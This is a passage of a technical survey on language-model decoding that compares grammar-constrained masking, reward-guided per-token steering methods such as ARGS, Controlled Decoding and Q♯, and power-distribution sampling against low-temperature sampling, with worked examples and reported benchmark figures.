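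The JSON results are more informative. Nie and colleagues defined five small sets of valid JSON strings, with fixed formatting and no free text, and ran Qwen3-8B on every prefix to calculate the masked distribution and the posterior exactly. The total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions was between 0.174 and 0.681 for the four sets with 3 to 24 strings, and 0.244 for the fifth set, which had 2,000. When the researchers reworded the prompts for the four smallest sets, the TV averaged 0.405 and never fell below 0.119.

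The errors affect fields that a program would act on. In the smallest set, which has three possible status messages, the posterior probability of "error" is 8.8%, but a masked speculative decoder produced it 26.8% of the time. In another set, masking raises the probability of one value of a "type" field from 1.7% to 43.8%. In the set with the largest total variation distance, the most probable output under masking differs from the most probable output under the posterior.

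For sets this small, the exact correction works in practice. Nie and colleagues added it to a working speculative decoder, which reduced the mean TV on the four small sets from 0.350 to 0.017 and slowed generation by about 12%. The method requires a list of all valid strings or a compact description of them. It does not extend to JSON with free-text fields.

### Why one step of look-ahead can make things worse

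To compare estimates that need less compute, Nie and colleagues returned to the bracket language but replaced Qwen3-8B with a toy language model, for which the average look-ahead value is 0.467. The figures below are therefore not comparable with the 0.996 above.

| Estimate of ψ* | TV from the posterior | Extra model runs per position |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: 1 for every allowed token (plain masking) | 0.418 | 0 |
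| One step, reusing current probabilities | 0.359 | 0 |
| One step, with new probabilities | 0.290 | 1.4 |
| Eight random completions per candidate | 0.018 | 86 |
| Exact, computed in advance | 0.014 | 0 |

The remaining 0.014 in the last row is noise from estimating the TV with 10,000 samples.

The one-step estimate adds up the probabilities of the tokens that the grammar would allow immediately after the candidate. The correct probabilities are the model's next-token probabilities with the candidate appended, but computing them takes an extra model run for each candidate. The faster version uses the probabilities for the current position instead.

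This shortcut can go badly wrong. Suppose a field must contain "ok" or "error", and the model gives "o" a probability of 0.6 as the first letter and "e" a probability of 0.3, then almost always finishes either word correctly. Masking correctly gives "ok" two thirds of the time. The shortcut's estimate for "o" is the probability of "k" as a first letter, say 0.001, and its estimate for "e" is the probability of "r" as a first letter, say 0.01. Reweighting by these estimates raises "error" from 33% to 83%.

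In tests on four small JSON languages with a toy model, the low-compute estimate increased the TV in three cases, for example from 0.843 to 0.880, and reduced it in the fourth from 0.247 to 0.008. Using the correct probabilities removes this error, but the estimate still accounts only for the next token. It is always too high, by the probability that the next token is allowed but the response fails later.

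Nie and colleagues also trained a small network to predict ψ* from features of the grammar and the model's probabilities. On toy-model JSON languages left out of its training, it reduced the mean TV from 0.584 to 0.326. With Qwen3-8B and new schemas, it reduced the mean TV only from 0.510 to 0.498, so there is little evidence yet that such a predictor transfers between schemas.

### Backtracking, parser states and automata

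Li and colleagues motivate AdapTrack with the example of a programmer who wants to compute the rank of a matrix in PyTorch 2.0, a machine-learning library. A code model assigns 57% probability to `matrix_rank`, which was removed from this version, 19% to its replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. The mask allows the token `matrix` because `matrix_power` starts with it. After `matrix_`, the model assigns 99.6% to `rank`, but the mask blocks it, so the sampler usually writes `power`. Masked sampling therefore produces `matrix_power` 58% of the time and `linalg.matrix_rank` 20% of the time, although `linalg.matrix_rank` is 96 times as likely as `matrix_power` without the mask.

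AdapTrack uses the same kind of estimates as ASAp, but applies them to the response it is generating. When the mask removes a token, the estimates for the earlier prefixes fall, which lowers the probabilities that the earlier tokens should have had. AdapTrack keeps each earlier token with probability equal to its new probability divided by its old one. Otherwise it goes back to that token's position and draws a different one. In the PyTorch example, the probability of `matrix` falls from 60.46% to 0.55%, so AdapTrack keeps it less than 1% of the time.

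In the five-digit example, a first digit of 0 must pass four of these checks, with probabilities 2/3, 3/5, 5/9 and 9/17. Their product is 2/17, so AdapTrack writes 00000 with probability 1/17 on its first response. ASAp's first response, by contrast, has the full bias of masking. Li and colleagues prove that the strings AdapTrack has explored have the same odds relative to each other as they do under the model.

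Özgü and colleagues explore before generation begins. They draw 1,000 unconstrained responses for each grammar and record the parser state, the lexer state and the next token at every position. A small classifier learns to predict from these whether the response will be valid. During generation, they multiply the probability of each allowed token by the classifier's prediction. With Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers, the simplest version that used all these features reduced the mean KL(σ ‖ q) from 0.16 to 0.04. It did better than masking on three of four SQL queries and worse on the fourth, which joined two tables.

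This result warrants caution for two reasons. The KL covers only valid strings that appeared among 1,000 samples from the model, so it ignores any probability a method gives to valid strings the model would hardly ever write, and some of masking's worst errors involve such strings. The classifier also needs valid examples, and for the bracket language, 1,000 unconstrained responses from Qwen3-8B would almost certainly include none.

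Dang and colleagues represent the constraint as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. They work backwards from the length limit to find the states from which a valid ending is still reachable in the remaining steps, and mask every token that leads elsewhere. This made all outputs valid in their function-calling test, but bias remains because the scores are only 0 and 1. Their second method combines the automaton with a hidden Markov model trained to imitate the language model, to estimate ψ*. Both methods serve as proposals for sequential Monte Carlo, which corrects the remaining error by weighting several partial responses.

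| Method | Source of the look-ahead | Reported cost | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAp | Invalid tokens found in earlier responses | 5.6 times masking's time on the binary-number grammars; 84 minutes for one response with a full SQL grammar | Many samples from the same prompt |
| AdapTrack | Invalid tokens found in the current response | 20% to 60% more model calls than masking | Freedom to revise text already written |
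| Parser-state classifier | 1,000 earlier responses | About the same time as masking, after a few minutes of training | A grammar that many requests share |
| Automaton with hidden Markov model | A simplified copy of the language model | 3 to 9 times masking's time, after a few GPU-hours of preparation | A constraint that fits a finite automaton |

The second requirement matters for applications that show text to the user as the model writes it. But the backtracking is usually short. In Li and colleagues' tests, a limit of two to eight tokens gave most of the benefit.

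### Effects on accuracy

The largest measured effect on accuracy comes from a test that Li and colleagues designed to trigger the problem. Models had to call one of 419 functions whose names had changed between versions of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. With the newer version, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B chose the right call 6% of the time without a constraint, 11% with masking and 51% with AdapTrack. On 1,000 real GitHub files that use these functions, the figures for Qwen2.5 Coder 7B were 22%, 36% and 49%.

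The effect on ordinary programming is smaller. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B solved 65.4% without a constraint, 64.2% with a mask that enforced correct types, and 69.2% with AdapTrack. These results use greedy decoding, which the proof about sampling does not cover. With random sampling and three attempts per problem, masking solved 70.7% and AdapTrack 72.2%.

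Correcting the distribution does not fix a constraint that is itself wrong. On MBPP, a similar benchmark, StarCoder2 7B solved 56.7% of problems without a constraint, 52.1% with masking and 54.4% with AdapTrack. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the type checker, which apparently rejects some correct programs.

Dang and colleagues' results show that an approximate look-ahead can also reduce accuracy. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to write SQL queries and checked whether each query returned the right answer. With one particle, where resampling can't correct errors, plain masking scored 59.8% and the hidden Markov model proposal scored 56.2%. With eight particles, masking scored 67.2% and the proposal scored 69.1%. Increasing the number of particles from one to eight improved masking by more than seven points, while switching from masking to the proposal at eight particles added about two.

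Masking does little harm when all the allowed tokens are about equally likely to lead to a valid string. On four of Özgü and colleagues' 14 grammars, masking already had a KL from the target below 0.05. On one of these, a classifier that used only the next token raised the KL from 0.006 to 0.177. Nie and colleagues also found only small gaps for a simple pattern, a run of a's followed by a run of b's, because the model mostly writes valid continuations anyway. The risk is greatest when a valid string with low probability under the model begins like an invalid one with much higher probability, as with `matrix_power` and `matrix_rank`.

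The local normalisers reveal many of these cases at no extra cost. After `matrix_`, for example, Z_t was only about 0.004.

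## What goes wrong when a reward model steers each token?

A mask can only allow a token or forbid it. Qualities such as helpfulness come in degrees, and a decoder that aims for them needs a score for each candidate token. Most reward-guided decoders have the same form:

q(v | s) ∝ p0(v | s) exp( U(sv)/β ),

where U(sv) is a score for the prefix that ends in v, and the sign ∝ means that the decoder renormalises over the candidates. The rule is exact when U is the soft value V, which is β times the log of the look-ahead value.

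Most other choices of U agree with the reward r on finished responses. Subtracting U(s) from every candidate's score leaves q unchanged, so we can treat each token's score as U(sv) − U(s). Over a whole response, these differences add up to r(y) minus a constant. These decoders therefore give each finished response the right total score, and their errors come from how they divide it among the tokens.

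### Scoring an unfinished response

The simplest choice for U is the output of an ordinary reward model on the unfinished text. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, append each of the k most probable tokens to the text in turn, run the reward model on each result, and compute

log p0(v | s) + w × r(sv),

where w corresponds to 1/β. The decoder then takes the token with the highest score or samples from the renormalised scores. Each new token costs k runs of the reward model.

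In their main test, Khanov and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations in which people chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. With k = 10 and w = 1.5, the average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding, and GPT-4 rated the steered reply at least as good as the greedy one 64.33% of the time. The same reward model steered the replies and scored them, and the average reward started to fall once w became too large. The researchers suspected that a large w favours short-term reward.

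A reward model trained on pairs of complete responses has a loss that depends only on its scores for complete text. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that its scores for prefixes can therefore be arbitrary. A response's final score is the sum of its tokens' contributions, and many sets of contributions give the same sum. Training permits a solution in which every prefix scores zero and the last token contributes the whole reward. A decoder using that reward model would follow the base model until the final token. The proof shows that training doesn't guarantee sensible prefix scores, but a real network might still produce them, since unfinished text resembles finished text.

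A recent test suggests that steering each token with a reward model often does not improve the response. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran ARGS on two small models and scored the output with a separate reward model. On 100 harmful requests, ARGS raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B from −6.47 to −3.51. On 100 general instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, it lowered the same model's average score from 1.81 to −9.57.

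The 2024 paper's remedy is to train the reward model on prefixes. If one response beat another, the training treats its first i tokens as better than the other's first i, for every i. When GPT2-large summarized Reddit posts, this raised the average reward from 1.57 for ARGS to 2.06 with greedy selection and 2.36 with sampling. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that retrains the language model, reached 2.41. On HH-RLHF with Llama-2-7B, the average reward rose only from −0.97 for ARGS to −0.88, a difference well within the standard error of 0.19.

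Prefix training still does not produce the posterior. Rashid and colleagues prove that their next-token rule is proportional to a ratio of two policies, one optimised for prefixes of length i and the other for length i − 1. The exact rule is also a ratio, but both parts come from the same distribution over whole responses. Prefix training does not force the scores to satisfy the recursion that links a prefix's look-ahead value to the values one token later.

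The scores also depend on which responses are in the training data. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with three comparisons. The best response beats a mediocre one, and the mediocre one beats two bad ones. The best response and the two bad ones begin with the same tokens, so this shared opening wins one comparison and loses two. Prefix training gives this opening a one-in-three chance of beating the mediocre one, although it is the only way to reach the best response.

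### Expected reward under the base model

Controlled Decoding looks further ahead. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a network to predict the average reward that the base model will earn if it completes the prefix:

R(s) = Σ p0(rest | s) r(s followed by rest).

They then use R as U. This does look ahead, but it averages r, whereas the exact rule averages exp(r/β) and then takes the logarithm.

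Suppose that tokens A and B are equally likely under the base model. A always leads to a reward of 0.5. B leads to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal chance, depending on one later token. Both have an expected reward of 0.5, so Controlled Decoding picks each of them half the time. At β = 0.1 the look-ahead values are

ψ*(A) = exp(5) ≈ 148, and ψ*(B) = ½ exp(10) + ½ ≈ 11,014.

The posterior multiplies B's odds by about 74 and picks it 98.7% of the time.

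Yet Controlled Decoding solves its own optimisation problem perfectly. At each prefix, the problem is to choose next-token probabilities that maximise

Σ_v q(v | s) R(sv) − β KL( q(· | s) ‖ p0(· | s) ),

and the formula with U = R is the exact solution. The objective leaves out all later steering, although after B the decoder chooses the good ending almost every time. On the whole-response objective J, which includes the cost of that later steering, B is therefore worth 0.93, not 0.5. Controlled Decoding scores 0.715 on J in this example, while the posterior scores 0.863. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their per-token objective is more restrictive than the whole-response one.

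R(s) never exceeds V(s). When future rewards vary little compared with β, the difference is roughly their variance divided by 2β. At β = 1, the posterior multiplies B's odds by only 1.13, so the tie is nearly correct. The expected reward is a good approximation when steering is weak, when the ending is almost certain, or when all the candidates leave about the same uncertainty.

Mudgal and colleagues also use R to choose among blocks of text. The decoder samples K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest R, and repeats. They report that this method reaches the same reward as best-of-K over whole responses while using a K up to ten times smaller.

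### The best possible ending

Rashid and colleagues (2025) object to R for a different reason. In their example, one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The expected rewards are 0 and 4, so Controlled Decoding scores the second prefix higher, although only the first can lead to the best response. Rashid and colleagues conclude that a prefix's score should not depend on the base model. Their method, FaRMA, trains a network to score each prefix by the reward of its best completion.

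Whether the second prefix is the wrong choice depends on β. If the base model gives the two prefixes equal probability, the posterior gives more probability to the risky one when β is below about 2.96 and to the safe one when β is above it. The exact look-ahead depends on the base model because σ contains p0. The reward of the best completion matches V only in the limit of small β, and at ordinary values of β it can be far from V. If a prefix has a one-in-a-million chance of earning a reward of 1 and otherwise earns nothing, its V at β = 0.1 is about 0.002, while FaRMA's target score is 1.

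FaRMA is faster than the older decoders because its network scores every token in the vocabulary in one run, whereas they run the reward model once per candidate. On Reddit summaries by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, ARGS made about 597 reward-model calls per response and FaRMA made 53. Generating 100 summaries took FaRMA 5 minutes, while ARGS, prefix training and Controlled Decoding each took about 30. FaRMA also had the highest average reward, 2.05, compared with 1.46 for ARGS, 1.56 for prefix training, 1.15 for Controlled Decoding and 0.98 for the unsteered model. These averages do not show which method comes closest to σ, because a decoder can get a high reward by moving far from the base model.

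### Learning the distribution of future rewards

In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) compute the soft value itself, V = β log E[exp(r/β)]. Their network predicts how likely each possible reward is, and the decoder calculates V from this prediction. The network outputs a histogram for a graded reward and only the chance of success, p, for a 0-or-1 reward. The prediction does not depend on β, so one trained network works at any steering strength.

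To collect training data, Q♯ starts a response with the current steered model, lets the base model finish it from a random point, and records the final reward. The network therefore trains on prefixes that the steered model reaches, but it still learns to predict the rewards of the base model's completions.

With a 0-or-1 reward, R(s) equals p, so Controlled Decoding and Q♯ use the same number and differ only in the formula they apply to it. Controlled Decoding multiplies a token's probability by exp(p/β), while Q♯'s exact rule multiplies it by 1 + p(exp(1/β) − 1). Suppose β = 0.1 and one candidate succeeds 2% of the time and another 1%. The exact rule doubles the odds of the better one, while Controlled Decoding raises them by only 11%. If the chances are 90% and 50%, the exact rule multiplies the odds by 1.8 and Controlled Decoding multiplies them by 55. In general, Controlled Decoding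 steers too weakly where p is below β and too strongly where p is above it. As β shrinks, the exact rule's effect on the odds approaches the ratio of the two chances, but Controlled Decoding's grows without limit.

Zhou and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on 500 harder competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They used a 1-billion-parameter network to guide 8-billion-parameter models. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one attempt each and the KL from the base model.

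| Model and test | Unsteered | Controlled Decoding | Q♯ | KL, Controlled Decoding | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The gaps in accuracy between the two methods are small enough to be due to chance, although all four favour Q♯. They may also come from Q♯'s different training loss or its two rounds of data collection. When Zhou and colleagues trained Q♯ with a squared-error loss like Controlled Decoding's, its accuracy fell by 0.9 points on GSM8K validation problems and 2 points on MATH ones.

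The KL results are much clearer. In every row, Q♯'s KL is at most half of Controlled Decoding's. When the researchers lowered β on the GSM8K validation problems, Controlled Decoding's KL rose steeply and its accuracy eventually fell below the unsteered model's, while Q♯ remained stable. The two formulas predict this for a model that solves most of its problems, because p is then usually well above β.

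Controlled Decoding did about as well as Q♯ on a task with little uncertainty. The model is given a graph with several paths leading out from a centre and must write the path to a specified goal. After ordinary training, it picks the first step at random and then follows that path correctly. Both decoders corrected the first step and came close to perfect accuracy, while several methods that retrain the model did no better than random choice. Once the model has taken the first step, the outcome is nearly certain, so the expected reward and the soft value are almost equal.

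Zhou and colleagues also prove that Controlled Decoding can choose worse as steering gets stronger. In their example, the left branch always earns 0.1, while the right branch earns 1 with a 5% chance and 0 otherwise. As β shrinks, Controlled Decoding always goes left, because the expected reward there is 0.1, compared with 0.05 on the right. The optimal policy goes right and takes the path that earns 1. They add that Controlled Decoding can also end up with a higher KL. But their calculation covers only the choice of branch. Reaching the ending that earns 1 adds log 20, or about 3 nats, to the KL of going right, so the left branch has the higher KL only if the base model chooses it less than a twentieth as often as the right one.

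### Look-ahead with a tuned model

R is too low because the base model poorly predicts how a steered response will end. *Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) therefore completes each candidate with a model already tuned for the reward. It scores the candidate by the reward of the completed response and uses this score to reweight the tuned model's next-token probabilities, with a second strength parameter α in place of β.

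If the tuned model has reached σ, its expected reward from a prefix equals V plus β times the KL it will accumulate over the rest of the response. The score is too high because it doesn't subtract this KL term. A more important departure from the posterior is that the method applies another reward tilt to the tuned model's next-token probabilities, which already contain the exact look-ahead.

The following table applies each score to the earlier tokens A and B at β = 0.1, with α also at 0.1.

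| Decoder | Score of A | Score of B | Factor on B's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled Decoding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Q♯ (exact) | 0.5 | 0.93 | 74 |
| FaRMA | 0.5 | 1 | 148 |
| Transfer Q | 0.5 | almost 1 | about 11,000 |

Transfer Q's stated aim is to maximize reward, not to match the posterior σ, so overshooting σ is partly intended. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a limit on how far Transfer Q can move from the base model, but the limit grows with response length. For a 100-token response with rewards between 0 and 1 and α = β = 1, the limit is 101 nats.

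In the Transfer Q experiments, the method's average reward was up to 1.45 times that of Controlled Decoding, and GPT-4 rated its responses at least as good in 65% to 67% of comparisons. These tests used an approximation of Controlled Decoding without its trained network, so the comparison is less informative. Transfer Q also requires a lot of computation. With ten candidates per token and one completion for each, a 100-token response requires generating about 50,000 tokens. In the 2026 test by Hu and colleagues, Transfer Q did better than the base model on harmful requests but worse on AlpacaEval with both Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B.

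### Steering a large model with two small ones

Rearranging the formula for σ gives

r(y) = β log( σ(y)/p0(y) ) + β log Z.

A tuned model and its untuned original therefore contain a reward function between them. This suggests a way to steer a large model p0 without a reward model. Take a small untuned model u and its tuned version t, and sample from

q(v | s) ∝ p0(v | s) × t(v | s) / u(v | s).

Two runs of a small model score the whole vocabulary, and nobody has to retrain the large one.

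If tuning makes t equal to the small model's posterior, the exact next-token rule implies that the ratio is the look-ahead value after v divided by the look-ahead value before v, both calculated for responses that u completes. The large model may complete them quite differently. For example, suppose a mathematics problem has two solutions, an elegant one with one difficult step and a long, routine one. The small model finishes the elegant solution correctly 1% of the time and the routine one 20%, while the large model manages 80% and 40%. With correctness as a hard constraint, the ratio gives the routine opening 20 times the weight of the elegant one, although the exact rule for the large model gives the elegant opening twice the weight of the routine one.

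Over a whole response, the ratios multiply to exp(r(y)/β) divided by a constant, regardless of which large model they steer. This total is correct, but the method again divides it incorrectly among the tokens. A sampler could in principle correct this error with the product of local normalisers.

A small guide can avoid this problem. Q♯'s guide learns from completions by the model it will steer, so its look-ahead reflects how that model continues a text. A 1-billion-parameter guide raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter guide raised it to 64.1%. A mismatched look-ahead can still be useful. Mudgal and colleagues report that their network improved a base model it had not been trained for, and *GenARM* (Xu, 2025) uses small reward models that score next tokens to align larger language models.

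### Steering only at uncertain tokens

All these decoders intervene at every token, but Hu and colleagues steer only when the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution exceeds a threshold. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token. It is low when one token has almost all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Above the threshold, their decoder reweights the candidates by a learned estimate of expected reward. Otherwise it samples from the base model.

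They compared this entropy rule with steering at random positions, at the start of the response, and at tokens that the model's attention pattern marks as turning points. The entropy rule worked best across both models and both types of prompt. Steering only the first tokens was competitive on harmful requests when the budget was small but fell behind on general instructions.

Nearly all the models scored best with 20% to 80% of tokens steered. Steering more brought no gain and sometimes lowered the score. Steering about 20% usually matched choosing the best of eight complete responses, with roughly a quarter of the compute. With 20% to 40% steered, untuned Qwen3 models matched their officially tuned versions on most of the benchmarks. Untuned Llama 3 models did so on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the untuned models' less fluent text.

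If the look-ahead were exact, skipping tokens could never bring the output closer to σ. Skipping presumably helps by avoiding errors in the scores, and Hu and colleagues point to noise in the value estimates. Where the base model is nearly certain of the next token, steering can improve little, but a bad estimate can still make the output worse.

A token can still be important when entropy is low. A base model may start to comply with a harmful request with high confidence, and the decoder would then not steer it. Hu and colleagues list this as a limitation, although in their tests harmful prompts tended to produce higher entropy and so received more steering.

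### Reshaping the reward

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, change the reward and leave the decoder as it is. They argue that the posterior σ can serve a user badly when the base model has a strong bias. In their example, the base model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. At β = 1, σ still gives the slanted answer 77% of the time. Changing the rewards to 0 and 3 lowers this to 31% and raises the user's average benefit from 1.23 to 1.69.

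With only two answers, this has the same effect as lowering β to a third, but with more answers the two remedies differ. Wang and colleagues find that, among rewards between 0 and a cap B, the one that gives the user the highest average benefit under the resulting posterior assigns B to every response whose benefit is above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. For each prompt, the threshold equals the steered model's average benefit on that prompt. In practice, they estimate the threshold from ten base-model responses and replace the sharp step with a smooth curve.

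Reshaping raised the average reward of ARGS in all four combinations of two datasets with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, for example from 3.26 to 3.40 in one and from 2.97 to 3.29 in another. In the two Qwen settings, it raised the average reward of Controlled Decoding from 3.09 to 3.23 and from 3.10 to 3.37. GPT-4 judged the reshaped version at least as good as the original in 67% of comparisons, but this counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods would also score above 50%.

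Reshaping the reward changes the target posterior but does not help the decoder approximate it more closely. If a prefix has probability p of ending above the sharp threshold, Controlled Decoding still uses exp(pB/β), whereas the exact rule uses 1 + p(exp(B/β) − 1). In the two Llama settings, Wang and colleagues found that Controlled Decoding did not improve on the base model even with the original reward, and they left it out of the comparison.

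## Is a lower temperature the same as sharpening whole responses?

The rewards in the previous sections came from a grammar, a verifier or a second network, all outside the language model. The model's own probabilities can also serve as the reward, and per-token reweighting then amounts to sampling at a lower temperature.

### The model's own probability as the reward

At temperature 1/α, a sampler raises each next-token probability to the power α and renormalises:

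q(v | s) = p0(v | s)^α / Z_t(s), with Z_t(s) = Σ_v p0(v | s)^α.

With α = 2, a token that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. The power distribution applies the same operation to whole responses:

σ(y) = p0(y)^α / Z, with Z = Σ p0(y)^α.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) shows that this σ is the optimum of the objective J when the reward is log p0(y). The weight p0(y) exp(log p0(y)/β) equals p0(y) to the power 1 + 1/β, so α = 1 + 1/β. Most experiments use α = 4, which means β = 1/3.

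The potential is then p0(y)³, the probability that three more independent draws from the base model would all produce y. So σ is the distribution of a response given that four independent draws are identical.

Interest in the power distribution comes from the hypothesis that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability on solutions the base model already rates highly. If so, sampling from the power distribution should give similar accuracy without any training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* and describe the belief that sampling at a low temperature is equivalent to sampling from the power distribution as a common misconception.

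Temperature sampling is the myopic sampler for this target, with p0(v | s)^(α−1) as the score for each token. Like any myopic sampler, it is exact only if the product of the local normalisers is the same for every response. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives this condition for temperature sampling.

### One likely ending or three unlikely ones

Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6. Only one token can follow A, and three equally likely tokens can follow B. The table uses α = 2.

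| Response | Base model | Power distribution | Temperature 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and its only ending | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| B and any one of its endings | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

With α = 2, the power distribution squares the probability of each whole response. The one response that starts with A gets weight 0.4² = 0.16, and the three that start with B get 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 in total, so a sample starts with A 57% of the time. Temperature sampling squares the probabilities of the first token instead, which gives 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 0.6² = 0.36 for B, so a sample starts with B 69% of the time. This lowers the probability of the most probable response from 40% under the base model to 31%. As α grows, temperature sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always starts with B, while the power distribution concentrates on the response that starts with A.

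Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in another paper called *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that temperature sampling and the power distribution can be almost disjoint even when responses are only two tokens long. In their construction, the first token B is several times as likely as A but has many equally likely endings. With α = 4, B three times as likely as A, and 100 endings, temperature sampling starts with A about 1% of the time, while the power distribution does so more than 99.9% of the time.

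*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the difference affects correctness. A model asked for 2 + 2 either starts to plan, with probability 0.4, and is then correct 95% of the time, or guesses, with probability 0.6, and is correct 55% of the time. At α = 4, the model plans 16.5% of the time under temperature sampling and 55% under the power distribution. This works out to 74% correct answers under temperature sampling and 86% under the power distribution, compared with 71% for the base model. The power distribution favours right answers here only because the example assumes that probability is spread more thinly over wrong answers than over right ones.

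### The missing factor

The exact next-token rule for the power distribution, as Ji and colleagues derive it, is

σ(v | s) ∝ p0(v | s)^α × ζ(sv), with ζ(sv) = Σ p0(rest | sv)^α,

where the sum runs over every way of finishing the response. Temperature sampling leaves out ζ. In the two-token example ζ is 1 after A and 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 after B.

ζ measures how concentrated the continuation is. The Rényi entropy of order α, a relative of the usual entropy, is

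H_α = log( Σ p^α ) / (1 − α),

so ζ = exp( −(α − 1) H_α ). If a continuation has N equally likely forms, H_α is log N. Tomihari and Sato prove that the odds of token a against token b under the power distribution equal their odds under temperature sampling times

exp( −(α − 1) (H_α after a − H_α after b) ).

At α = 4, if a token's continuations have one extra nat of entropy, sharpening whole responses makes its odds about 20 times lower than temperature sampling does. Continuations of several hundred tokens can easily differ in entropy by more than one nat, so the correction can in principle be very large.

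### Revising a draft

Karan and Du avoid computing ζ by using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard Markov chain method that needs only ratios of probabilities. Their sampler keeps a draft. It picks a random position, rewrites everything after that position at temperature 1/α, and decides at random whether to keep the new version y′ or the old one y. It accepts the new version with probability

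min( 1, p0(y′)^α q(y | y′) / ( p0(y)^α q(y′ | y) ) ),

where q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ from y. With this way of rewriting, the fraction reduces to the product of the local normalisers along the new ending, divided by the same product along the old one. The sampler thus tends to accept rewrites in which the model was more certain at each step. With enough revisions the draft follows σ exactly. In practice Karan and Du extend the draft in blocks of 192 tokens and make ten revisions after each block.

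They tested two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini on MATH500, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. For comparison, they used the same models after training with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on mathematics problems with known answers. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with each method.

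| Model and test | Base model | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
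| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

With the Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming, which the GRPO training had not covered. The Phi comparison is less informative because GRPO made that model worse at programming. But in eight of the nine rows, lowering the temperature alone gave more than 60% of power sampling's improvement over the base model. The remaining gap is between 1.5 and 15 points, and the smaller gaps on GPQA could easily be due to chance.

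Power sampling also generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for a typical MATH500 answer of 679 tokens. Each revision rewrites on average half of the text so far, so this multiple grows in proportion to the length of the answer and would be far larger for long chains of reasoning. Response time increases even more than the number of tokens, because each revision has to wait for the one before. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) measured response times on MATH500 that were 16 to 28 times those of ordinary sampling.

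### Cheaper ways to reach the same target

Ji and colleagues estimate ζ directly. It equals the average of p0(rest | sv)^(α−1) over completions sampled from the base model, so their sampler takes eight candidates, draws eight continuations for each, and averages. The estimates appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the next-token rule, which introduces a bias. A jackknife correction, which repeats the calculation with one continuation left out at a time, removes most of this bias. Without it, accuracy fell by 4.3% on average. At α = 4 the average is over cubed probabilities, so a single very likely continuation can dominate it, and eight samples may miss that continuation. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they report 75.8% accuracy at 0.22 minutes per problem, compared with 2.5 minutes for the Markov chain.

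Power-SMC writes 64 responses in parallel at temperature 1/α, without looking ahead. Periodically, it copies the partial responses with high weights and drops those with low ones. A response's weight is the product of its local normalisers Z_t so far. Azizi and colleagues prove that, among proposals that use only the text already written, sampling at temperature 1/α is the only one for which each step's weight does not depend on the token drawn. Since log Z_t is −(α − 1) times the Rényi entropy of the next token, a response loses weight wherever the model's probability was spread over several tokens. Raising the exponent gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens stops a few responses from dominating too early, and added about two points.

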